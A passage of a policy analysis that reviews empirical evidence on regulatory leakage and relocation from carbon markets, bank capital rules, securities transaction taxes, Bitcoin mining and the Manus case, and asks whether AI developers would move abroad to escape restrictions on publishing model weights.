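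The fuel matters because a gas plant emits roughly half as much carbon dioxide per unit of electricity as a coal plant. If the region closes a coal plant and imports gas power instead, emissions from the imported power offset part of the cut, but total emissions still fall. Falling gas prices encouraged the same switch at the time, so researchers have had trouble isolating the effect of the carbon market.

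Forecasts of leakage are high for electricity. California's leakage rate was 45% in one model. Another study estimated a rate of 42% for a policy that replaces coal with gas, and possibly more than 100% in total if American mines exported the coal that domestic power stations no longer burned.

In the terms of the relocation objection, this is substitution by outside suppliers. The power stations already existed and were already connected to the customers, so their owners only had to run them for more hours. A government that looked for leakage by counting the companies that had left would have missed all of it.

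### Free permits and low prices

The effects in Europe may have been small because firms paid little to pollute, which would make them less reassuring. The EU gave many factories most of their permits for free because it feared they would leave, and for years the rest were cheap. Permits cost €13.52 on average between 2005 and 2012 and fell as low as €0.72 in 2007. Chen and colleagues note that most of the studies of goods trade come from this period of free and cheap permits.

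In theory, free permits offer less protection than they seem to. A firm that cuts production can sell the permits it no longer needs, so the carbon price still gives it a reason to produce less in Europe. But a firm that closes a plant can lose its future free permits, which gives it a reason to keep the plant open.

D'Arcangelo and Galeotti (2022), in *Environmental Policy and Investment Location*, tested the explanation directly. They studied where about 4,000 firms covered by the EU carbon market built new production capacity between 2005 and 2012. They used each firm's energy use to estimate what it would pay for carbon in each possible location, after subtracting any free permits. They then estimated how much this cost affected the firm's choice of country.

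D'Arcangelo and Galeotti found that higher carbon costs made a firm less likely to invest in Europe. The effect was statistically significant when they used each firm's own energy use, but not when they used industry averages, as most earlier researchers had. Some of the older findings of no effect may therefore reflect coarse data.

Using the model, they estimated that Europe would have lost €73 million of investment over the whole period, or 0.17% of the total, without any free permits. The EU was giving away about two billion permits a year, worth around €27 billion at the average price. Not all of them were meant to keep firms from leaving, but they were a very expensive way to retain new investment.

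Raising the permit price to €30 would have caused a larger loss, €443 million, or about 1% of investment by the same measure. That is still small, but the estimate is less certain than the one for free permits. Permits never cost €30 during those years, so the estimate extrapolates beyond what the firms had experienced, and permits have since traded at more than twice that price. The estimate also covers only new plants, so it leaves out customers lost to foreign producers and plants that European firms allowed to run down.

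Evidence from elsewhere also suggests that protections such as free permits don't fully explain why studies find little relocation. The Clean Air Act gave companies no free permits to offset the cost of its requirements, yet Hanna found that only a small share of assets moved. Researchers have also used differences in energy prices between countries as a stand-in for a carbon price, because firms pay energy prices in full. According to Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, these studies tend to find small effects on trade, and only in energy-intensive industries. The Chinese trials show that a low carbon price does not guarantee low leakage.

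The third-phase study is the best evidence of leakage. It found leakage after the EU had tightened its rules, while most earlier work had found little. However, permits cost less than €10 for the first five years of that phase, so high prices can't fully explain the result. Firms may also have been reacting to the declining supply of free permits or to the prospect of much stricter rules later, since both matter to a company choosing a site for the next thirty years.

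Managers' statements are another reason for caution. Martin and colleagues interviewed managers at about 800 European manufacturers and found that regulated firms were more likely than others to say they would consider cutting back in Europe, by up to 10%, in response to future carbon prices. Most later studies of firms' behaviour suggest a smaller response. The managers may have exaggerated, since they knew their industry could get free permits if it seemed at risk of leaving, but they may also have been describing how they would respond to a level of regulation that did not yet exist.

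Free emissions permits probably explain little of why new investment stayed in Europe before 2013, and low carbon prices may explain more. Nobody has yet observed what happens when a region charges a high carbon price for decades without protecting its industry, while its trading partners charge nothing.

### Which industries moved

In *Footloose and Pollution-Free*, Ederington, Levinson and Minier (2005) used data on 382 American industries between 1978 and 1992 to test whether the industries that spend most on pollution control are the quickest to leave, as they should be if cost were the main reason for moving. Across all industries and trading partners, the effect of pollution costs on net imports was too small to distinguish from zero. But in trade with countries outside the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), the effect was clear, and a 10% rise in an industry's pollution costs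 increased net imports by about 2%.

They then measured how footloose each industry was, meaning how easily it could move. They used three indicators:

- the cost of transporting its products
- the value of its buildings and other structures relative to its sales
- how strongly its firms clustered together, which can make it costly for any one of them to leave.

A 10% rise in pollution costs increased net imports by about 3.2% in the most mobile industries and about 0.4% in the least mobile. Most of the difference came from the second indicator, the money tied up in buildings and structures. Once this was taken into account, transport costs and clustering added little that could be measured reliably.

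Heavily polluting industries were less sensitive to rising pollution costs than cleaner ones, the opposite of what one would expect if only cost mattered. The difference almost disappeared when Ederington and colleagues accounted for how easily each industry could move. Polluting industries had stayed because they were hard to move, which also helps explain why early studies that averaged over all industries found so little effect.

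Cement is the clearest example of an industry that stays. It had the highest plant costs of any industry in the study and the second-highest transport costs, because cement is heavy for its price. Flat glass and pulp mills also had very expensive plants. By contrast, book publishers and makers of bicycles and motorcycles had little invested in buildings, while jewellery, aircraft and office computers were cheap to transport relative to their value. Most of these mobile industries pollute little, so environmental rules gave them hardly any reason to move.

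European evidence shows much the same pattern. Studies of cement, steel and aluminium under the early EU carbon market found no increase in net imports attributable to it. The German multinationals that did invest more abroad were in less capital-intensive industries. D'Arcangelo and Galeotti point out that the EU had not classified these industries as at risk of leaving. Its criteria emphasised carbon costs and exposure to trade, so the EU gave valuable protection to some firms that were unlikely to move and overlooked others that could.

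In Italy, the increase in foreign production was strongest in industries that trade a lot. Saleem and Gozgor think some chemicals and basic manufacturing inputs are also fairly easy to shift. They expect steel and cement firms to respond more slowly, by producing less at home, putting off new investment or importing more half-finished materials, while keeping their existing plants where they are.

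## What studies of banks and financial markets have found

Finance is a harder test for a unilateral rule than manufacturing because business can move abroad more easily. A cement company has to build a plant in another country to escape a pollution rule, while a bank may only have to record a loan in the accounts of a foreign office it already owns to escape a lending rule. An investor can send an order to a broker in London as easily as to one in Stockholm. Finance is also a closer match for model weights, which a developer can upload from anywhere.

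Banks can choose between regulators because each country mostly regulates the banks chartered on its own territory. A bank that lends to foreign customers from its home offices stays under its home country's rules. A subsidiary, which is a separate company chartered abroad, follows the rules of the country where it operates. A foreign branch is part of the parent bank and usually follows the capital rules of the parent's home country. Capital rules require a bank to fund part of its lending with shareholders' money, which absorbs losses but costs the bank more than deposits do. Banks therefore have a reason to prefer countries that require less shareholder funding.

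### Lending to countries with laxer rules

Houston, Lin and Ma (2012), in *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows*, tested whether banks send more money to countries with looser regulation. They used Bank for International Settlements figures on lending and other investments by banks from 26 mostly rich countries in 120 recipient countries between 1996 and 2007. They measured how strict each country's rules were using three worldwide surveys of bank regulators. They compared how fast lending grew between each pair of countries, allowing for income, population, distance, language and lasting differences between countries.

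Foreign lending grew by an average of 2.9% a year, and it grew faster when the lenders' home country had strict rules and the recipient country had lax ones. Growth was 2.25 percentage points higher in the recipient country with the fewest limits on banks' activities, such as selling insurance or investing in property, than in the one with the most. Capital rules that were stricter by one standard deviation, a typical difference between countries, raised growth by about 1.05 points when they applied in the lenders' home country and reduced it by 0.77 points when they applied in the recipient country. The findings for disclosure rules and supervisors' powers followed the same pattern.

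These effects are large compared with average growth but small compared with its standard deviation of 11.3 points. Regulation shifted a noticeable amount of lending but did not determine where most of it went. Houston and colleagues did not measure how much lending each rule had prevented at home, so the figures are not leakage rates.

Causation could also run the other way, since a government might tighten its rules because foreign money is pouring in, or loosen them to win back banks that have left. Houston and colleagues tried to address this by comparing each country with itself over time, controlling for its growth prospects and checking whether changes in rules preceded changes in lending. They also used instruments, including income inequality, latitude and the average strictness of other countries' rules, and got somewhat larger estimates. Some of these instruments are questionable,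 because inequality could affect bank lending other than through the rules, and latitude, which never changes, does little to explain why lending to one country rose or fell. Houston and colleagues acknowledge that such problems are hard to eliminate.

Houston and colleagues found that differences in regulation had a far stronger effect on lending to countries with above-average protection for property and creditors than on lending to other countries. The effect was also much stronger for developed countries than for developing ones. Light regulation is little use to a bank in a country whose courts won't enforce a loan contract. Good legal protection also attracted money in its own right. In their estimates of total lending into each country, a one-standard-deviation improvement in creditors' rights raised annual growth by about 6 points, while an equivalent loosening of disclosure rules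 raised it by 1.2.

Houston and colleagues also looked at where 301 large banks had foreign offices in 2008. Banks from strict countries were more likely to have a subsidiary in a given foreign country, especially if that country's rules were lax. A one-standard-deviation increase in restrictions at home raised the likelihood by about 6% to 10%. But the office data come from a single year, so they can't show whether banks opened the offices after their home rules tightened.

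### Where banks book their loans

When a German bank lends to a company in a country with lax capital rules, those rules apply only if the bank's subsidiary there makes the loan, while German rules still apply if the head office in Frankfurt makes it. The lending figures that Houston and colleagues used count both kinds of loan as German lending to that country. Demirgüç-Kunt, Horváth and Huizinga (2019) argued in *Regulatory arbitrage and cross-border syndicated loans* that such figures therefore can't provide conclusive evidence of arbitrage.

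The researchers studied syndicated loans, which several banks make jointly to one borrower, because the records show which office of each bank took part. Their data covered about 149,000 contributions to such loans between 1995 and 2016 by banks based in ten countries. They called a loan "arbitraged" if a bank made it through a subsidiary in a country with looser capital rules than the bank's home country.

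The share of arbitraged loans peaked at about 8% in 2000 and has been below 1% since the 2008 financial crisis. In 2000, about 54% of loans went to borrowers in countries with looser capital rules than the lender's home country, the pattern Houston and colleagues interpreted as arbitrage. Most of that lending therefore stayed under capital rules at least as strict as those at home. Even the 8% may overstate deliberate avoidance, since a bank may use a foreign subsidiary simply because it is close to the customer.

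Still, Demirgüç-Kunt and colleagues did find that in every year from 1999 to 2007, banks with offices in several countries tended to book loans in those with looser capital rules. They found no such tendency in any year from 2008 to 2014, although countries' capital rules had not become more alike. One possible reason is that subsidiaries in lax countries could no longer lend as they had before the crisis. Another is that regulators began to enforce their rules more firmly on banks' foreign operations. If the second explanation is right, a government can reduce such arbitrage by its own firms without persuading other countries to copy its rules.

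American banks also chose between regulators. *The Role of Regulatory Arbitrage in U.S. Banks' International Lending Flows* (Temesvary, 2015) covers the most internationally active of them in 82 foreign countries from 2003 to 2013. These banks were more likely to enter countries with looser capital and disclosure rules than the United States, and more likely to leave countries with more restrictions on banks' activities or stricter deposit insurance schemes. In countries with more powerful and independent regulators, they lent less through local subsidiaries and more from the United States, where American regulators supervised the loans.

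### Buying banks abroad

A bank can also enter a laxer country by buying a bank there. In *Regulatory Arbitrage and Cross-Border Bank Acquisitions*, Andrew Karolyi and Alvaro Taboada compared 916 cross-border purchases of majority stakes in banks between 1995 and 2012 with about 7,300 domestic deals, across 78 countries. The cross-border buyers tended to come from countries with stronger supervision, more limits on banks' activities and stricter capital rules than the targets' countries had.

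This might mean banks were looking for places to take excessive risks at the expense of foreign taxpayers. But the purchases could also be fairly harmless, if well-supervised banks were escaping needlessly costly restrictions and bringing better oversight to the banks they bought.

Karolyi and Taboada favour the more benign reading, partly because the target's shares and the combined value of the two banks rose more in response to deals where the buyer came from a country with stricter rules. Investors evidently did not expect these deals to destroy value. Strict rules at home also explained the pattern better than lax rules abroad, and buyers from strict countries did not necessarily choose the countries with the weakest regulation.

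The share-price evidence is less reassuring about safety than about profits, because shareholders can gain from a deal either when the new owners run the bank better or when they can take risks whose worst losses would fall on others. The buyers' reluctance to seek out the weakest regulators is better evidence against a race to the bottom, and it is consistent with Houston and colleagues' finding that lax rules alone attract little money.

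### Lenders outside the rule

British bank regulation is the closest parallel in finance to foreign substitution. It makes it possible to measure how much of a rule's effect foreign lenders undid, which none of the studies above does. Between 1998 and 2007, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's bank regulator, set a separate minimum capital ratio for each bank it supervised. The minimums ranged from 8% to 23% of a bank's risk-adjusted assets and averaged about 11%.

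Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek (2014), in *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?*, used confidential regulatory data on 104 banks subject to the FSA's capital requirements, of which 48 were British-owned and 56 were subsidiaries of foreign banks. The data also covered 173 British branches of foreign banks. These branches followed their home countries' capital rules, typically a flat 8%, instead of the FSA's.

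Aiyar and colleagues had to rule out that the FSA raised a bank's requirement because of how the bank was lending. The FSA's reviews concentrated on a bank's organisation, systems and reporting, not its loan growth, and changes in the requirements did not follow changes in losses on bad loans. This made the changes reasonably close to an experiment, although Aiyar and colleagues could not definitively exclude other explanations.

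When the FSA raised a bank's requirement by one percentage point, growth in the bank's lending to businesses outside finance fell by 5.7 to 8 percentage points. To see whether foreign branches made up for this reduction, Aiyar and colleagues matched each branch with regulated banks that lent to the same industries. For a branch that lent mainly to hotels, for example, they checked whether the FSA had tightened requirements for the banks that financed hotels.

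For every percentage point by which tighter requirements cut the regulated banks' lending growth, the matched branches increased theirs by about three points. The branches were much smaller, with average quarterly lending of £630 million compared with £9.5 billion for a regulated bank, but there were more of them. Aiyar and colleagues combined these figures to estimate the leakage rate:

3.0 × (0.63 ÷ 9.5) × (173 ÷ 104) ≈ 0.33

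Foreign branches replaced about a third of the lending that the regulated banks cut. They already had offices, staff and customers in Britain, so they did not have to move.

The full leakage rate was probably higher, because the estimate leaves out loans made directly from abroad and money that companies raised by selling bonds or shares. Some of the measured leakage may also have been lending that moved between parts of the same bank. In preliminary work, Aiyar and colleagues found that foreign banks with both a subsidiary and a branch in Britain shifted loans from the regulated subsidiary to the unregulated branch. This shift was stronger than the one between unrelated lenders.

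One reason substitution was only partial is that a bank has to assess each new business borrower, negotiate detailed terms and monitor the loan afterwards. It also needs some capital for every additional loan, even under laxer rules. Extra downloads of published weights require none of this, so the British figure is no guide to how far foreign developers would offset a restriction on weights.

### Two taxes on share trading

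Sweden and Britain both taxed share trading in the 1980s, with very different results. Sweden introduced its tax in January 1984, partly to raise revenue and partly out of resentment of high pay in finance, an industry many trade unionists considered unproductive. The buyer and seller each paid 0.5% of a trade's value. In July 1986 the government doubled the rate to 1%, so an investor who bought shares and later sold them paid 2% in total.

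Campbell and Froot (1994), in *International Experiences with Securities Transaction Taxes*, compared the two countries. Sweden had in effect taxed the services of Swedish brokers, so a foreign investor could avoid the tax by trading Swedish shares through a broker elsewhere. In 1988, only 27% of trading in Ericsson, the most actively traded Swedish company, took place in Stockholm. Most of the rest was in London. The following figures, from Sweden's central bank, show Stockholm's average share of trading in large Swedish companies across Stockholm, London and New York:

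| Shares | 1988 | 1989 | 1990 | 1991 | 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All shares | 61% | 57% | 56% | 52% | 56% |
| Shares that foreigners could own | 47% | 42% | 42% | 40% | 50% |

Sweden halved the tax in January 1991 and abolished it that December. Stockholm's share of trading then recovered, especially in stocks that foreigners could own, but a lot of trading stayed abroad. The tax therefore can't explain all the trading in London, and its exact contribution is hard to establish without figures from before 1988.

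Payments by large American investors are clearer evidence of avoidance. In 1987 they paid 68% of the tax that the official rate implied on their trades in Swedish shares. By 1990 they paid 13%, although the rate had not changed. They still traded Swedish shares about as often, relative to their trading elsewhere, so they seem to have moved their trades instead of giving them up. Swedish investors could not avoid the tax so easily, because they needed a company or legal residence abroad and the government charged them three times the normal tax on money they moved there. Many seem to have traded less instead.

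The shift abroad took years. Campbell and Froot suggest that firms needed time to build staff and expertise in new places. Barr and Sellin, two economists at Sweden's central bank, add in *Throwing sand in the gears* that trading abroad became especially noticeable after Sweden lifted its controls on moving capital. An estimate of leakage from the tax's first year or two would probably have been too low.

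In January 1989, Sweden extended the tax to bonds and related contracts at much lower rates. The tax on buying and selling a long-term bond was only 0.03%, yet bond trading in the first week was about 85% below its level in the summer of 1987. Trading in futures, which are contracts to buy or sell later at a set price, was down by about 98%. Traders switched to untaxed Swedish contracts that did almost the same job, and very little of the business went abroad. The finance ministry had expected 1.5 billion kronor a year from the extension but received about 50 million. The government abolished this part of the tax after 15 months.

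The British tax on share trading, known as stamp duty, has lasted much longer. It dates from 1694 and was still in force more than three centuries later, according to *Financial Transaction Taxes* (2016). The rate has been 0.5% since 1986. The duty falls on the legal transfer of ownership of a British share, and the buyer has to pay it before becoming the registered owner, wherever the buyer lives and whichever broker arranges the trade. Brokers in London can trade most foreign shares without incurring the duty, so the duty gives them little reason to leave.

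The large American investors who avoided most of the Swedish tax paid close to the full British duty on their trades in British shares. The comparison is imperfect because the Swedish tax was four times as high, which gave them a stronger reason to avoid it. But if they could have avoided the British duty just by using a foreign broker, many would presumably have done so even at 0.5%. The duty raised £830 million in the 1992–93 financial year.

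Some investors still avoided the duty by buying American depositary receipts, which are certificates that represent shares held by a bank and that change hands without a new entry in the company's register. Britain responded by charging three times the normal rate when shares were first exchanged for receipts, but receipts still accounted for 16% of trading in British shares in the second half of 1992. Other investors used futures, which were exempt, or traded less. The payments by American investors do not include trades in receipts or futures, so they make the duty look harder to avoid than it was.

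France introduced a tax on trading in its own companies' shares in 2012, and Italy did the same in 2013. These taxes also apply to foreign buyers. *Dodging Robin Hood* (Coelho, 2014) found very large responses, as investors changed the timing of trades, switched between trading platforms or bought other financial products. Because such a tax applies wherever the share is traded, investors cannot avoid it just by trading in another country, but they can still avoid it by buying something else.

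### What the rule attaches to

Moving trades abroad helped investors escape the Swedish tax because it was charged on the use of Swedish brokers, whom they could replace with foreign ones. It did much less to help them avoid the British duty, because even a foreign broker could not make them the registered owner of a British share without the transfer that triggered the duty. The FSA's capital requirements applied only to banks chartered in Britain, so branches of foreign banks could lend to the same British businesses without meeting them. Bank regulators have since tried to close this gap through reciprocity, in which a regulator requires its own banks to follow another country's rule when they operate there.

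Developers could avoid a ban that covered only uploads from home territory by uploading from abroad, the same weakness the Swedish tax had. If the ban applied to a developer wherever it published, the developer would have to move its legal seat or give up control of the model to escape it. Developers that were foreign from the start would be outside both kinds of ban, like the foreign branches in London.

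Foreign buyers pay the British duty because they need legal recognition as the share's owner, and only a transfer under British law can provide it. Running a downloaded model requires no such recognition from any country. For its rule to apply to foreign developers in the same way, a government would have to tie it to something else they want and cannot get elsewhere, such as permission to sell to its citizens.

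## When activity relocates, and whether AI developers fit the pattern

Pollution rules have moved a little industry abroad, and financial rules have moved rather more business. In both fields, activity tended to move under the same conditions:

1. The rule is costly compared with the firm's other costs. Levinson and Taylor attributed a much larger share of import growth to regulation in the American industries whose pollution costs had risen most.
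2. Little ties the activity to its present place. Rising pollution costs increased net imports about eight times as much in the most mobile American industries as in the least mobile.
3. The destination has good institutions and the inputs that the activity needs. Lax bank rules attracted foreign lending mainly to countries that protected property and creditors.
4. The rule attaches to a location that the firm can change. A foreign broker helped investors escape Sweden's tax on share trading but not Britain's.
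5. There is new investment to redirect, because new projects move before existing operations do. Studies of carbon markets found clearer effects on investment than on trade.

AI developers meet some of these conditions and not others, and the answer depends a good deal on which developer one has in mind.

### What a developer gains by publishing

A ban on publishing weights deprives a developer of the benefits of publishing them. Downloads usually bring in no money, so the benefits are indirect. Outside programmers find faults and build tools for the model, engineers want to work for the company that made it, and some people who try the free version later pay for the hosted one.

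Published weights also appeal to customers who fear losing access. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to two of its hosted models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models for everyone. The next day the Chinese laboratory Z.ai released GLM-5.2, advertising it as a model any company could download and run on its own hardware (Graylin and Rosenwasser 2026, *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*). Washington later reversed the order, but Graylin and Rosenwasser think the loss of trust will be hard to repair.

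A ban on publishing model weights takes almost nothing away from companies that sell access to private models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and might even help them by removing free competitors.

A company built around open release has much more to lose. Reflection AI, an American start-up, raised $2 billion in October 2025 to build open models that could compete with the best private ones. A ban would remove the basis of that plan, though the company might keep part of its income by delivering weights privately to customers under contract, if the law allowed it. Such companies matter most to the relocation objection because they have both a strong reason to move and the ability to train a capable new model after moving.

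Small groups that adapt existing models are the hardest for a country to restrict. A day after Z.ai's release, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published its own model, built on Alibaba's Qwen. Work like this takes a few people and some rented chips. An individual could do it from almost anywhere and upload the result anonymously, without having to move. But these groups depend on weights that others have published. Once a model is public, they can strip out its safeguards or improve it at a particular task, which is a real danger. If no developer publishes the original, they have nothing to adapt, even if they move abroad.

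Safety rules that stop short of a ban affect developers differently, by making them pay for compliance. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) cites estimates that the EU AI Act could require up to €400,000 to bring some systems and models into compliance, and add up to 17% to development costs. The €400,000 would be trivial for a company that spends billions on training, but not for a start-up with five employees. A 17% increase would be serious for any developer, but it is an upper estimate, and nobody has shown that it applies to the largest models.

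### What holds a developer in place

Training a very capable model takes a large data centre, and most of the largest are in the United States. Pilz and colleagues estimated in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that the country had about 75% of the computing power in the AI supercomputers they had catalogued, compared with 15% for China. The largest at the time was xAI's Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee. Graylin and Rosenwasser put the largest cloud companies' spending on AI infrastructure at roughly $725 billion in 2026. In the study of American industries, money tied up in buildings was the best predictor that an industry would stay put, so on this measure AI looks likely to stay, like cement and unlike jewellery.

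One weakness of the comparison is that the company training a model often doesn't own the data centre. Anthropic, for example, rents much of its computing power from Amazon and Google. A developer that rents can sign its next contract in another country if a provider there has enough spare capacity. A finished model's weights fit on a portable drive, so the need for computing power limits where a developer can train future models more than where it can take its current one.

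American rules on chip exports limit where developers could move. In October 2022, the United States began restricting sales of the most advanced AI chips to China through a licence requirement. A year later, it extended the requirement to companies headquartered in China, wherever they wanted to use the chips. The US government has since approved limited sales of one powerful chip, Nvidia's H200, but the Chinese government discouraged Chinese laboratories from buying it, to create demand for domestic chips. An American developer that moved to China would probably have to train on worse hardware.

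The United Arab Emirates has money, energy and plans for a very large AI campus, but the campus depends on American chips that need American export licences. Washington could presumably use those licences to restrict the publication of weights. Britain, France and Japan look like better destinations for a developer leaving the United States, because they have reliable courts, skilled engineers and easier access to chips. Condition 3 is therefore only a small obstacle to relocation, unless those countries adopt the same restriction.

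Staff are easier to move than data centres, and many have already moved once. Graylin and Rosenwasser cite a count by the think tank MacroPolo in which more than two-thirds of the leading AI researchers working in the United States had trained abroad. They add that up to 70% of technical staff at the top laboratories are foreign-born. These workers may still be reluctant to leave. They came for the pay, universities and colleagues, and an engineer on a work visa who follows an employer abroad usually gives up the right to live in the United States.

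Immigration rules may push more AI work abroad than limits on releasing weights would. The economist Britta Glennon found that when American multinationals could not get enough H-1B visas, the main visa for skilled workers, they hired more people at their foreign affiliates, especially in Canada, India and China. In September 2025 the US government put a $100,000 fee on many new H-1B applications. The order to Anthropic the following June also restricted foreign workers as a side effect, because its ban on access by foreign nationals applied to many of the company's own engineers.

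Investors also limit where a developer can move. An American company that moved to London could keep its American shareholders, but one that moved to Beijing would face US rules that largely bar investment in Chinese AI. Customers limit a developer's location less, because it can sell hosted access across borders, though it must still follow the rules of the countries it sells to.

### Bitcoin mining after China's ban

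Bitcoin mining shows how quickly computing hardware can move when almost nothing ties it to one place. Miners use specialised machines to compete to solve a numerical puzzle, and the winner of each round receives new bitcoins. Mining was concentrated in China until May 2021, when the Chinese government announced a ban.

*The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans* (Ibañez, Ladda and colleagues, 2024) explains why economists would expect such a ban to displace mining instead of reducing it. The machines and the containers that house them are easy to ship, a site needs few workers, and miners can use electricity that never reaches the grid. The network also pays out the same number of new bitcoins however many machines take part, so when Chinese machines shut down, miners everywhere else earned more. The higher earnings draw machines to other countries until total computing power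 recovers, as long as the ban has not lowered the price of bitcoin. Machines last only two to five years, so even owners who never ship old ones abroad soon have to decide where to put the replacements.

Events closely matched this account. The network's total computing power fell by 38% in June 2021, roughly China's share at the time (Rauchs, *Geographic shift*, 2021). It reached its lowest point on 27 June and had almost recovered by 21 December (Cambridge Judge Business School, *Bitcoin mining*, 2022). *The Geopolitics behind the Cryptocurrency Mining in Kazakhstan* (2023) describes trucks full of processors crossing the border from China.

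The Cambridge researchers also estimated where the machines were. The last column below comes from a mining-industry data firm (Philpot 2026, *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update*), so it is only roughly comparable with the others.

| Share of world Bitcoin mining | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 46% | 0% reported | 21% | 12% |
| United States | 17% | 35% | 38% | 37% |
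| Kazakhstan | 8% | 18% | 13% | about 2% |
| Russia | 7% | 11% | 5% | 17% |

These shares exaggerate how much equipment had moved by August. Losing China's 46% would have raised the American share from 17% to about 31% even if no machine had crossed a border. Each country's computing power is better evidence. In the United States it rose from 26 to 71 exahashes per second (a measure of how many guesses the machines make) between June 2021 and January 2022, though some of that was new equipment. The ban sped up a shift that was already under way. American mining had been growing fast, and China's share had been falling since September 2019, when it was 75.5%, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New data reveals timeline of China's Bitcoin mining exodus*.

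Not all the miners left. China's reported share went from zero in August 2021 to 22% in September, and nobody could have built that many hidden sites in a month. The Cambridge researchers think many miners had probably kept working in secret, using foreign proxy servers to hide their location until they felt safer. The researchers locate miners by their internet addresses, a method that also shows mining in Germany and Ireland, where they know of hardly any. So part of the apparent move abroad that summer didn't happen. But the network's total computing power did fall, which means a large part of the Chinese industry shut down for a while.

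Enforcement has reduced covert mining without ending it. China's share of world mining had recovered to 14% by October 2025, helped by cheap electricity in Xinjiang and by local governments that had built more data centres than they could use, according to a Reuters report reprinted by GulfBase (2025). Shutdowns in Xinjiang that December took about 400,000 machines offline, according to Hashrate Index's first-quarter *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2026). China still had the third-largest share two quarters later.

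Kazakhstan's decline shows why the destination matters. Miners arrived quickly because the country was close and cheap, but they overloaded its power supply. Within months, outages and a week-long internet shutdown interrupted their work, and the government raised taxes on mining and later rationed electricity. By 2026 Kazakhstan had dropped out of the top ten mining countries.

AI chips are as easy to ship as mining machines, but training a large model takes many thousands of them in one place, with fast connections between them and a steady power supply. Miners can switch off instantly when electricity is scarce, but AI data centres can't yet, according to an executive at the mining company Luxor quoted by Philpot. These requirements rule out many of the remote places where miners went. Mining companies are also converting some of their sites for AI, with more than $70 billion of contracts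 announced. They keep the land and the power connection and change the machines, which suggests that for AI the site is harder to replace than the hardware.

There is no fixed reward for publishing weights either. If an American laboratory stopped, publishers abroad might gain users and attention, but unlike the remaining miners, they would not automatically earn more. But publishing secretly is much easier than mining secretly, because a miner has to hide a building that uses electricity all day, while an anonymous publisher has to hide one upload. The training run behind a frontier model would be far harder to conceal than the upload.

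### How Manus left China

Manus is a well-documented case of an AI company moving between countries. Its parent, Butterfly Effect, started in China in 2022. In March 2025 it launched Manus as an AI agent, a program that works with little supervision on tasks such as screening CVs or analysing shares. The company ran Manus on models that other developers had trained and had no large data centre, so it could move more easily than most AI companies.

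Manus's founders moved to Singapore in May 2025, according to reporting by The Information that The Decoder summarised in *The startup behind Manus AI shuts down its entire China team*. In June the head of product confirmed that the headquarters had moved too. The company had already registered a Singaporean entity in August 2023, according to TechNode's *Manus trims China team, relocates core staff to Singapore headquarters* (2025). By mid-2025 a holding company in the Cayman Islands and an operating company in Singapore had replaced the structure centred on Beijing, according to Marina Zhang (2026), a researcher at the University of Technology Sydney.

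On 8 July the technology outlet TMTPost reported that Manus had moved more than 40 core technical employees and had about 120 people in China (Zhang, 2025). Marina Zhang counts the 40 among the 120 and writes that Manus laid off the rest, but the original report is unclear on whether the 120 included those who had already moved. Either way, Manus moved a few dozen engineers, while a laboratory that trains frontier models would have to move hundreds or thousands.

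Manus told Chinese media that it had adjusted some teams to work more efficiently, but American policy probably explains more of its move to Singapore. The venture capital firm Benchmark had just led a $75 million investment in the company, and the US Treasury was reviewing whether this broke the rules on investing in Chinese AI. Gordon (2026), in *China’s decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal*, adds that a Singaporean company could hope to buy advanced chips that the United States would not sell to a Chinese one. Manus also wanted American customers, many of whom saw Chinese connections as a risk. The company was therefore at least partly escaping American restrictions on Chinese firms by no longer appearing to be one, and no AI safety rule was involved.

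In December 2025 Meta announced that it would buy Manus for about $2 billion and that the start-up would close its remaining Chinese operations. Within two weeks China's commerce ministry was investigating whether Manus had developed its core technology in China and, if so, whether moving it abroad had complied with Chinese export law. The government also barred the two co-founders from leaving the country, according to the Financial Times. On 27 April 2026 China's main economic planning agency blocked the purchase and ordered the parties to undo it, although Manus employees had already joined Meta and Chinese investors had been paid. Manus announced in August that the deal was over, and TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026) reported that the company was operating independently again under its original founders.

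Beijing undid the sale, but the order it published did not concern the move to Singapore. It could act because the founders were within reach and because a $2 billion purchase involves contracts and payments that the parties can reverse. A developer that went abroad to publish a model would need no buyer, so there would be no sale to reverse. If its founders were out of reach when the weights went online, the home government could punish the company's remaining staff or seize its assets, but it could not withdraw the weights.

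### What the home government can hold back

China has since made departure harder. Rules in force since 1 July 2026 extend government oversight to every stage of a foreign investment, from approval to what happens to the profits. The draft export controls of October would also restrict the technology itself. Rong (荣, 2026) explains in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article in the magazine South Reviews, that they would cover a large model if it took at least 10^26 operations to train, had at least two trillion parameters or ranked among the world's ten best. A developer would need permission to transfer ownership of such a model abroad, license it to foreigners, sell them control of the company or install an unpublished version overseas. Technology that developers have already made public would be exempt.

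Since 15 September, the Chinese government has also been able to stop a citizen from leaving the country after a breach of export or technology-trade rules that may endanger industrial or technological security, according to CMS's *China strengthens counter-sanctions and export control regime* (2026). Song and Guan, writing for the law firm Han Kun, point out that a person's occupation or employer is not sufficient grounds. In practice, the authorities seem able to restrict travel more broadly. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI experts in private firms now required to secure approval* cites a Bloomberg report that leading AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now need approval to travel abroad, and that officials choose them for their importance to China's AI ambitions. By late September, the requirement also covered the spouses and children of some executives, as InternetUA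 relayed in *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026).

The United States has nothing like this for engineers at private companies. Its power is mainly over technology and money. It can treat sending a model abroad as an export, as it did with Anthropic, and it can forbid some work by Americans overseas. Since October 2022, for example, Americans have needed a licence to support the production of advanced chips in China. Washington could therefore make it illegal to send a finished model to a foreign office for publication. It would be much harder to stop the engineers who made the model from resigning, moving to Paris and training another one. They would still need money, chips and perhaps a year or more, and by then a foreign developer might have published something equivalent.

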